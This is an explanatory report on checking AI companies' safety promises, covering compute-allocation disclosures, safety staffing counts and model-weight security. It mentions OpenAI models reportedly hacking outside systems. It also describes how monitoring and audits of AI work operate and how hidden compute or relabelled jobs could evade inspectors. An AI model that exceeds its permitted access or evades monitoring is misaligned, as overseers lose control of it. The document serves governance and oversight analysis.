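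A single week is a weak basis for judging a company, particularly when the company picks the week. If safety work stays at 6 units while the rest of research and development drops from 94 units to 44 because a big training run has ended, safety's share doubles to 12 percent even though the company is doing no more safety work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer and put its largest planned run on hold. Meanwhile, it ran smaller training jobs and tested its safeguards. A snapshot from those two weeks would probably have shown an unusually high safety share.

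Anthropic probably did not pick an unusually favorable week, since 6 percent is not a figure a company would choose to advertise. The figure is decent evidence of the rough scale of safety research at one company in the summer of 2026, but it does not show a trend. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor the same metrics. Until they start work, outsiders have to take the company's word for the number.

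### From logs to a published figure

Dean and Larsen designed their method for slowing AI development, which they and others call "pacing". They want companies to shift compute from making models more capable to other uses, and to prove it through what they call verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing plan short of switching the chips off needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

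The company starts by building a database that accounts for all the compute it uses. For a research job, each entry records who owns the job, which chips it ran on and when, and the code and data it used. The entry also links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to the agent that started it. When a customer uses a model, the company records the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the exchange is later used for training. It also keeps the transcript, unless an agreement with the customer forbids this. Entries for monitoring systems link to the work those systems monitor.

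The links between jobs are the most useful part of the database for an auditor. A researcher can give a job any name, but a job labeled "safety evaluation" will look odd if it starts a large training run.

Next the company converts the chip-hours into one unit. AI classifiers sort some of the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities, and people sort the rest. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also makes them safer. The category covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI to support any of this work.

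The company also has to estimate how much of its compute was idle. Some chips are spares, some are being repaired, and some sit in new racks that are not yet in use. Without a believable estimate of idle time, a company could run a job in secret and report the chips as switched off.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company today and one from a company that has slowed down:

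| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the exchanges feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in the first column could accurately report a safety share of 4, 6 or 8 percent, depending on the denominator and what it counts as safety. Non-capabilities research takes 4 percent of all compute and 6 percent of research and development compute, the denominator that Anthropic used. Counting misuse classifiers as safety too raises the share of all compute to 8 percent.

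The company would publish its allocation regularly, for example every two weeks. Each report would cover the whole period since the last one, so the company could not report only the weeks that made it look good. The report would also explain the method, estimate the error, and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company would choose at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

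Thirty descriptions are enough to expose large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capabilities category really went to capabilities, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a hundredth did, the chance would be 26 percent for one report but well over 99 percent across a year's 26 reports. These figures hold only if a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company writes, and if the sample is drawn honestly, so the auditor should draw it.

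Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing it where false statements carry a penalty. They expect this to help even before an audit, because a chief executive who is accountable for the numbers will want staff to check them.

### How a company could cheat, and how much

A company's leaders could lie, or staff could conspire without the leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen worry more about two kinds of evasion that don't require an explicit lie, and they want companies to state in each report that they are doing neither.

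The simpler way to inflate the safety share is to classify capabilities work as safety work. Researchers who know their budget depends on the label will describe a project by its safety benefits, and may well believe the description.

The other is to use compute outside the company, where it never enters the database. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for, describes how this could work in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. An AI company sells access to its model to an outside firm. The firm uses the model to generate practice problems and graded answers, then sells them back as training data. The AI company's log shows the compute as ordinary service to a customer. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

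Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could limit error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This number is an estimate for a proposed system, and nobody has measured it in a real audit.

An error of that size matters much less for some promises than for others. The most natural reading is that it means 6 percent of the company's total compute, since the report covers how the total is divided. Dean and Larsen propose capping capabilities work at 15 percent, and roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. If auditors missed 6 percent, the true figure would be 21 percent, still a drastic cut from the 66 percent in their first example. A company that reported giving a fifth of its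 compute to safety might be giving 14 percent. But a company that reported 4 percent might be giving nothing, and the same error could account for all of Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute.

A minimum share for safety is easier to verify than a cap on capabilities work, because a cap requires auditors to rule out hidden capabilities work anywhere in the company. For a minimum, auditors can make the company identify the jobs it wants to count, then check only those jobs and the company's total compute. If the jobs take 6 percent of the compute, auditors can examine each large one closely. A 6 percent error in the total would hardly matter, since the calculated share would still be between 5.7 and 6.4 percent. Auditors would still have difficulty deciding whether the jobs really are safety work.

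### What counts as safety compute

No definition of safety compute is generally accepted. Casper and colleagues offer a narrow one in their third principle, which exempts an activity from a developer's compute count if its only purpose is to reduce risks to society and it does not make the model more capable. Their examples include removing images of child sexual abuse from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. The developer would have to justify each exemption in writing, because companies can present ordinary research as safety research, a practice known as "safetywashing".

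Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, define capabilities work rather than safety work. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress even if companies relabel their projects. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet these criteria, but they reject that rule mainly because it would leave companies no room to spend the remaining compute on safety or on serving the public. They would still much rather count a harmless project as capabilities than exclude one that advances capabilities. They also ignore activities that use little compute.

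Not all the computing power that a rule like this excludes from capabilities work goes to safety. Westover and Sheffield's exclusions include "narrow product development" as well as "narrow safety activities", so a company could raise its non-capabilities share by working on its app. A promise about safety would need a second rule to separate safety work from product development.

Monitoring is hard to classify because it plainly protects people but is not research. In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute needed for that work. This figure is easily confused with the 2023 pledge, but it describes an addition to part of the company's compute, not a share of the total. If the system covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would add 5 units to every 100, or slightly under 5 percent of the new total. Constantin did not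 report how much it covers.

If monitoring counts as safety compute, the share will rise and fall with the amount of work there is to monitor, even if the company's safety research doesn't change. It will also fall when engineers find a way to do the same monitoring with less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method at Anthropic. After the company's model Claude answers a user, Anthropic adds a short instruction telling it to assess whether the conversation was harmful. The model has already processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory, so the check takes only a few words of output.

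On one model, this low-compute check caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger separate classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent. Anthropic uses it in addition to its other defences. A company that replaced a compute-heavy classifier with this check would report less safety compute and might be almost as safe. If the company had promised a minimum share, it would have a reason to keep the wasteful classifier. It is sensible to report monitoring on its own line, as Dean and Larsen do, and to judge it by what it catches.

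Training that makes a model both safer and more useful, such as teaching it to follow instructions, is a much bigger measurement problem because there may be so much of it. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. Suppose a company spends 4 percent of its research compute on work that only improves safety, 16 percent on mixed work and 80 percent on pure capabilities. Dean and Larsen's rule excludes the mixed work, so the safety share is at most 4 percent. OpenAI's leaders said in 2024 that the company's pledge counted "safety efforts" across the company. By that standard, the share could be 20 percent.

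Counting half of the mixed work as safety would give 12 percent, but nobody has a principled way to choose the split. The strict rule is the best of these for an outsider, because its errors make the company look worse rather than better. However, some of the most valuable safety research may also improve the product, and a company that gets no credit for that research will have less reason to describe it honestly.

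The third difficulty has grown quickly. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, the Chinese site 凤凰网 reported. Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to find out why a model sometimes lies. The agent uses compute for its own reasoning and to train small models as experiments. It may also write a faster training program that the company's capabilities researchers later adopt, and the company may train its next model on the record of the agent's work.

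The first two uses look like safety compute. If the company reuses the program or the record, the job has improved capabilities, though nobody could have known this when it ran. Dean and Larsen's links between agents and the jobs they start would let an auditor trace part of the chain, and an auditor could reclassify a job months later if its products turned up in a training run. But no auditor could read all the records. Anthropic's systems made more than a billion agent decisions in August, so AI classifiers would have to do most of the sorting. If the company supplied the classifiers, the auditor would have to test them too.

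### Proposals for minimum shares

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests a rule that would avoid most of these judgements. The US government would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety.

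"Transparent" here means that the company publishes the results and the code. Auditors would then only need to check that the company had published a project, not decide whether it was really about safety. A company would have little reason to use this compute to make its models more capable, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

The proposal would change companies a great deal. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company today, non-capabilities research gets 4 percent of compute and serving customers gets about 21 percent. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of around 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum towards 25 percent only if the arrangement was producing almost only safety research.

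Some capabilities work continues despite publication. The group assumes in its model that the 25 percent of computing power spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly. Because 5 percent is already allowed for capabilities work, the effective amount would double to 10 percent.

Openness could also make the research worse. A company would not want to publish the code of its best models, so its safety researchers might study older or simpler ones and learn less about the best. To address this, the group suggests letting companies withhold some code with advance approval, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and letting researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. Each exception requires some of the judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, the group suggests, auditors could verify that the work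 is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capabilities insights in it.

Published research also does not show how many chips it took. A company could meet its minimum by running the same experiment a hundred times, and a high minimum would tempt companies to do this if, as Anthropic maintains, safety research needs less compute than frontier training. Readers could rerun some of the published code to check whether the claimed compute was plausible, but they could not tell whether the company had used it well. A cap on capabilities work avoids this problem because the company can use the remaining compute wherever it is most useful.

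### Checks that do not rely on the company's logs

An auditor who reads a company's database still has to trust that the entries describe real jobs and that no jobs are missing. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things that could already be verified or soon would be. The engineering needed to verify them is less advanced than the brief suggests.

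The most detailed design comes from Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes a treaty between rival states, each of which would cheat if it could and would use the inspections to steal the other's secrets. If the system worked in that setting, it should be more than adequate for a company and its auditor.

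Inspectors would attach network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines in a data centre. The taps turn each piece of data into a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the original. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the company keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company must load the matching data into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection. These computers check that the data matches the hashes, then rerun the computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. They release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on in advance.

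Since the company hands over the hashes before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose, it can't alter its records afterwards. Random checks can also catch rare violations. If one job in a thousand breaks the rules and inspectors check 3,000 jobs at random, they have about a 5 percent chance of missing every violation. A mismatch would not prove cheating, though, because hardware faults can also change a result. Cankaya wants both sides to agree, before the system goes into use, on how to investigate mismatches.

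Recomputation can prove that a training job used the code and data that the company declared. But someone would still have to apply one of the disputed rules to decide whether the job was safety research. The taps also do not help with data centres that inspectors do not know about.

Small hidden facilities may matter more than their size suggests. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes for verifying that chips are only running models, not training them, would probably be ineffective. These prototypes restrict communication between servers, because training usually requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. But in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, most of the work can be running the model and scoring its attempts. A developer could do that work on the 95 percent of its compute that inspectors monitor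 and covertly use the other 5 percent to train on the results.

Cankaya's system would use existing parts, and he thinks it should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. But his paper is a working draft, published so that experts could find its faults before anyone tries to break a real version in a laboratory. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, was still recommending that the US government and the industry form a consortium to build prototypes, set up hardware to test them, and coordinate building a first "fully verifiable data center".

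## Promises about the number of people working on safety

AI companies seldom promise a particular number of safety staff. They usually announce a team without saying how big it is or how much influence it has. Staff numbers would reflect safety work that compute figures leave out, such as planning tests, reading transcripts and arguing that a model is not ready for release. They also look easier to check than chip-hours, since employees have names and often public profiles.

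### What a staffing promise can mean

A company that promises to have people working on safety could mean that it has a safety team, that the team has a certain number of members, that the members are senior enough for executives to listen to them, or that the team can delay a release.

The existence of a safety team is the easiest of these for outsiders to see, because companies tend to announce new teams with a name and a leader. A promise to have a team is also the easiest to keep, because two people can count as a team and a company can keep the team's name after most of its members have left.

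Outsiders can only estimate the size of a safety team, but they can judge its seniority a little better because its leaders are often well known. Seniority mattered at OpenAI. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team lost its only influential advocate when Ilya Sutskever stopped working there.

A safety team's power to delay a release matters most, because its findings protect the public only if the company acts on them, however many researchers it has. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI had enough safety staff to notice a problem, but they could not make the company act on it.

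This power to delay releases is also the hardest to see from outside. A team that has never delayed a release may have no authority, may have found nothing serious, or may have persuaded colleagues to fix problems before anyone set a launch date. A company could make the promise checkable by adopting a written rule, for example that it will not release a model without the signature of a named safety officer, and that anyone who overrules the officer must record the reasons. An auditor could then compare the signatures with the release dates.

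### How outsiders count safety staff

Most outside counts start with profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, which employees write themselves and update late. For example, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks from its models. The newsletter Obsolete reported that in April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had taken a different job at the company three weeks earlier. Vague job titles probably cause larger errors, since a "member of technical staff" could be working on almost anything.

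Counting the people who write safety papers identifies safety researchers by their work. But it misses employees whose work the company does not publish, such as those who watch for misuse, and it includes people who helped with one paper and then went back to something else. The count also depends on what the company allows its staff to publish. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research about risks. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on readiness for very capable AI, gave publishing constraints as one reason for resigning that October. If the number of authors falls at such a company, it may have fewer safety researchers or just stricter rules on publication.

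Job advertisements are more up to date. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of the openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and these can reveal a lot about a company's plans. For example, Epoch AI inferred from seven robotics openings that OpenAI was working on training robots in simulation. However, an advertisement shows whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. A safety team that keeps losing people may advertise as often as one that is growing, and a single advertisement may fill several jobs or none.

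A company knows how many of its staff work on safety, but it chooses when to publish that number and whom to count. Outsiders are uncertain even about total staff numbers. Epoch AI warns that figures for OpenAI and Anthropic appear only sporadically, and that a number reported today may be months old.

The best recent estimate covering several companies comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson called it a rough estimate. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division), or about 3.4 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

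| Company | Full-time safety staff, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | About 170 (the remainder of Olson's total) |
| xAI | Two or three |
| Meta | Not in the count |

There seems to be no good public estimate for Meta. The total of 373 for the other companies is less exact than it looks, because more than half of it is a round number for OpenAI. Mentat also objects that the count doesn't define safety work. The count is still decent evidence that full-time safety staff are a small minority at these companies, because their share would be under 7 percent even if Olson missed half of them. It is much weaker evidence for ranking the companies, except for xAI, whose team was tiny by any definition.

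### Who counts

An engineer who builds filters to stop a chatbot from producing racist abuse is protecting users, and a company that promised to employ people on "safety" could fairly count that engineer. But the same engineer would not count towards a promise like OpenAI's in 2023, which was about controlling AI much smarter than people.

The choice between them depends partly on which dangers a person takes seriously. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the focus on AI's threat to humanity was overhyped. Someone who agrees with them might count the filter engineer first. The two kinds of work also overlap. Researchers who were mainly worried about future systems developed some of the best methods for stopping today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. A company could avoid most of this argument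 by publishing separate numbers for each kind of work.

The number of people a company reports as working on safety depends on how it counts those who do so part-time. Suppose a company has 50 full-time safety researchers and 300 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. It could truthfully report 50 people if it counts only full-time safety staff, 80 if it counts full-time equivalents, or 350 if it counts everyone who does some safety work. Full-time equivalents are the fairest measure of effort, but they rely on employees' estimates of how they spend their time, and an employee whose manager wants a high number will be tempted to round up.

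### The record at OpenAI

The history of OpenAI's safety teams is unusually public. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in May 2024. That August, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo thought those who left had not coordinated their departures, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

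Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave this estimate, and he was an open critic of the company. But he still had friends working on AGI safety there, and Goldman's article names ten people who had left, including Sutskever and his co-leader Jan Leike. That is most of the 14 departures his numbers imply, so the estimate is probably about right. The 16 may have been everyone then working on AGI safety, or only those who remained from the original 30. If he meant the latter, the estimate leaves out anyone OpenAI had hired since.

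In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning, without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Brundage resigned in October, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI readiness team, absorbing it into other departments. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at the company, left in November. Candela, who had taken over from Mądry, gave up the job in spring 2025.

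OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, whose members included five senior employees and several board members. By April 2025, only two of the five employees still had the same or similar jobs at the company. So outsiders could see turnover among senior safety staff fairly well, even when OpenAI did not announce it, but they could see much less of what happened to the people who had worked under those senior staff.

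### Spreading or cutting

OpenAI has responded that the work continues elsewhere in the company. After Candela's move, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including evaluations and safety mitigations. The company had put all safety governance under one committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group. The group's leadership rotates every year, which the spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. OpenAI named the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, but its updated framework did not identify the other members.

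A company can have good reasons to spread its safety staff across teams. Someone who works alongside the engineers building a model can catch a fault while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate safety team may see the model only when it is nearly finished. A separate team is also easy to deprive of resources, as the Superalignment researchers found.

A safety researcher on a product team usually answers to a manager whose job is to ship the product, and the research no longer has its own leader to argue for its budget. The work also becomes harder to check, even from inside the company. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it.

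A simple example shows why headcount alone cannot settle whether a company has spread its safety staff or cut them. Suppose it breaks up a team of 25 full-time researchers:

| What happens to the 25 | Full-time safety staff | People doing any safety work | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay together | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All move to product teams and spend half their time on safety | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
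| 13 leave and 12 carry on full-time | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the second case, the company could say it had kept everyone, while a critic could say it had no full-time safety researchers left. The reduction in effort is almost the same as if the company had lost 13 people.

To tell whether a company has dropped a safety team's work or only moved its researchers to other teams, an outsider would need to know where each member of the old team went, how much of their time still goes to the same research, and whether the company replaced those who left. Without this information, the best substitute is the company's published work. If the researchers have only moved, papers and test results on the same questions should keep appearing, perhaps after a gap. If they stop appearing, the company has either dropped the work or stopped publishing it.

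The time a company allows for testing is another clue. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. Just moving testers to other teams probably would not shorten testing that much, but better automated tests could save a lot of time.

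The evidence from 2024 suggests that OpenAI both spread safety work across other teams and lost safety researchers. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. But nearly half the group had left the company, and OpenAI would have had to hire others to spread their work in the same way.

OpenAI's safety work also seems to have changed. After Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out an approach that Kahn described as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories for making future models safe. A researcher who moves from theory to testing still counts as safety staff, even though the research that OpenAI created the Superalignment team to do has lost a person.

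Kokotajlo counted only OpenAI staff working on AGI safety, while Olson's count of roughly 200 safety staff was much broader, so Olson's figure does not show that the company later replaced the staff it had lost. Judging by Leike's 2023 estimate of how many people were aligning OpenAI's existing models, the company may have had 200 safety staff by a broad definition all along.

### When AI agents do the research

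Headcount covers only people, so it leaves out AI agents that do safety research. Counting agents as staff would make little sense, because a company can start a thousand copies and stop them within hours, and one long-running agent may do more than all of them. The compute the agents use is a better measure of how much they do, though it is hard to decide which of it counts as safety.

As AI agents lead more of the research, headcount becomes a poorer guide to how much safety research a company does. Two companies could each employ 50 safety researchers, but one might give each researcher enough compute to run 100 agents and the other only enough for five. The share of staff who work on safety could also mislead. If capabilities researchers get most of the agents, a safety team that makes up 3.4 percent of the staff may do a much smaller share of the work.

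Headcount would still show how many people are available to choose the questions, check the agents' results and object when something looks wrong. Employees can refuse to approve a release, resign, or warn people outside the company, whereas a company can retrain or switch off an agent that keeps objecting.

Safety staff can review only a small fraction of what AI agents do. Anthropic's agents made a billion or more decisions in August, so 200 full-time reviewers would have had at least 5 million each to check. In practice, other AI systems do most of the checking, and people look at the few decisions those systems flag. A useful staffing disclosure would therefore include how many people review flagged cases, how many cases each of them gets, and whether they can stop the work.

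### What the White House accord requires

In an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six companies each promised to have an internal team that checks whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended and whether the company has fixed the problems it has found, as Mascellino reported. The controls should cover a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The accord's title refers to "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies did not agree to set up anything like the Superalignment team.

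In December the companies agreed to form these teams by the end of the month. The White House says only that the teams will "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The published terms set no minimum size, budget or level of seniority for the team. A company could comply by assigning two or three people, as many as xAI had in Olson's count, or by renaming an existing team. The terms also give the team no power to delay a release. The team reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems the team finds. This lets safety staff raise problems without going through the executives in charge of a launch, which could matter a great deal if the committee meets often and the board is willing to overrule the chief executive. So far the companies have said only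 that they aim to hold one committee meeting by the end of January 2027.

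## Promises to keep model weights secure

A company may not know whether someone has stolen its model weights, though it knows how much compute and how many people it gives to safety research. An auditor who read all its records could also miss a theft that left no trace in them. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a security promise therefore has to judge the company's defences, which companies describe only in outline.

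### What a thief gets

The fullest public study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND (2024). It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

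Theft also removes the company's control over how a model is used. When customers use a model on the company's own servers, the company can screen their requests, keep records and close their accounts. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gives outsiders access to its most capable models over the internet so that the weights stay under its control. The company can't recall a stolen copy or screen requests to it when it runs elsewhere, and whoever has the copy can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

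A stolen model falls behind as the company trains better ones, and most thieves don't have enough chips to serve it to millions of people. But a group that wants help with a cyberattack needs only enough chips to run a few copies.

Stealing model weights can also undermine other safety measures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how governments could monitor every running copy of a model. They wrote that one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely, which would fail if even one copy were outside it.

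### Why a theft can stay hidden

A company may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because copying them doesn't disrupt its systems and an intruder skilled enough to reach them may also be skilled enough to hide. According to RAND, most intrusions by the best-resourced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

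A thief has good reason to keep quiet, because a company that learned of the theft would look for the weakness and fix it, and the thief could not use the same route to steal the next model. If an intelligence agency ran the stolen model only on its own computers, outsiders would see no sign of the theft. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that US law treat the theft of an advanced model's weights as a "critical safety incident", but a company can report only the thefts it discovers.

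RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks became known because the weights appeared online. People who want to share a model post its weights, but spies would probably keep them secret, so the few known leaks are poor evidence of how often spies succeed.

Companies promise to take measures to secure model weights rather than to prevent every theft, so neither a theft nor the absence of one proves whether a company kept its promise.

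Suppose ten serious attackers target one company each year, and its defences have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 40 percent. A second company's defences stop only half of all attackers, but it attracts just one a year, so its annual chance of a theft is 50 percent. Even someone who knew about every theft would need many years of results to tell which company was careless.

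### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and eight senior security staff at frontier companies. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. They found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and listed the defences a company would need against each class.

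| Level | Attacker the defences should probably stop | Some of the measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, login checks beyond a password, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
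| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. RAND's SL4 attackers can run such operations more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is for the handful of targets that a leading state cares about most. A company's security could therefore become inadequate without changing, if its model became more valuable to a foreign government.

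The scale makes a security promise much more exact by specifying the attacker, but it does not define the promise fully. RAND wrote that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So two people with full access to a company could agree on every security measure it had in place and still disagree about whether it had reached SL4.

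Outsiders would have less trouble judging a company's claim to have reached SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that level "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. Some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist.

The lists will also become outdated. RAND scored what attackers could do at the time and warned that their abilities might change substantially. If AI lets a criminal group do what only a state could do in 2024, a company that still follows the 2024 list for SL3 may no longer be safe from criminals.

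### How the defences work

Most of the defences depend on having few copies of the weights. Every extra copy is another target, and a company can't monitor copies it has lost track of. RAND's SL2 requires companies to keep weights on servers and off staff members' own devices. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes had weights on their laptops even after RAND's report appeared, but named no company. If the claim is right, some developers were failing to meet a requirement that RAND meant to stop fairly ordinary hackers.

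Companies can also restrict what people do with the copies that remain. Most researchers need to run or adjust a model but don't need to download the file. At SL3, even authorised staff use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

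Frontier models are so large that limiting outgoing data can greatly slow a thief. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, and a group of servers can send out no more than 100 kilobytes a second. At that rate the servers could send about 17,000 words of text every second, enough to answer many customers. But copying the weights through that connection would take about 230 days, which gives the company time to notice. If the company had a hundred such connections and the thief could use them all, copying would take just over two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure too. Some called it extremely useful, while others said it would fail to stop thieves and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

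Requiring several people to approve access prevents one dishonest or blackmailed employee from opening the weights alone. It also helps against hackers, because someone who steals one employee's password still needs a colleague's approval. Companies also add checks on employees, such as monitoring for unusual access. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of staff integrity and vetting of investors who might put pressure on the company.

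Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage but not while a model is running, because the chips have to work on the decrypted numbers. "Confidential computing" uses special hardware to protect the data during use, even from whoever runs the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next important step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

A promise to adopt these measures is valuable because they slow down research, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Every company has commercial reasons to stop a rival from stealing its model, but those reasons may not be enough to justify defending it against a foreign intelligence service.

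### What companies now promise

Anthropic has published more about its intended defences than most companies. In October 2024 it described planned controls that included temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, fake weights as bait for intruders, and regular searches for listening devices. It called the descriptions non-binding, but an earlier version of its safety framework had promised to start sweeping offices for hidden devices, as NBC6 reported. Such sweeps are on RAND's list for SL3. A promise to do them is easy to specify, but outsiders cannot observe whether the company keeps it.

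Anthropic's framework has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are easy to confuse with RAND's. The ASL-3 standard combines protection against theft with measures to stop users from misusing a model. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed it further to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

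Later that month, Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time when it released its model Claude Opus 4, as it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Anthropic's description of the change as a minor revision is hard to accept, because stopping insiders is a central purpose of RAND's SL3, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A company could meet the revised ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3.

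Anthropic published the change before the standard applied to any model, so it was not a secret breach. The timing also meant that nobody would ever test the company's defences against the old wording. Perhaps the security team had never meant the standard to cover skilled insiders and wanted the wording to reflect this, or perhaps the company found that it could not meet the old wording in time for the launch. Both explanations fit the public record.

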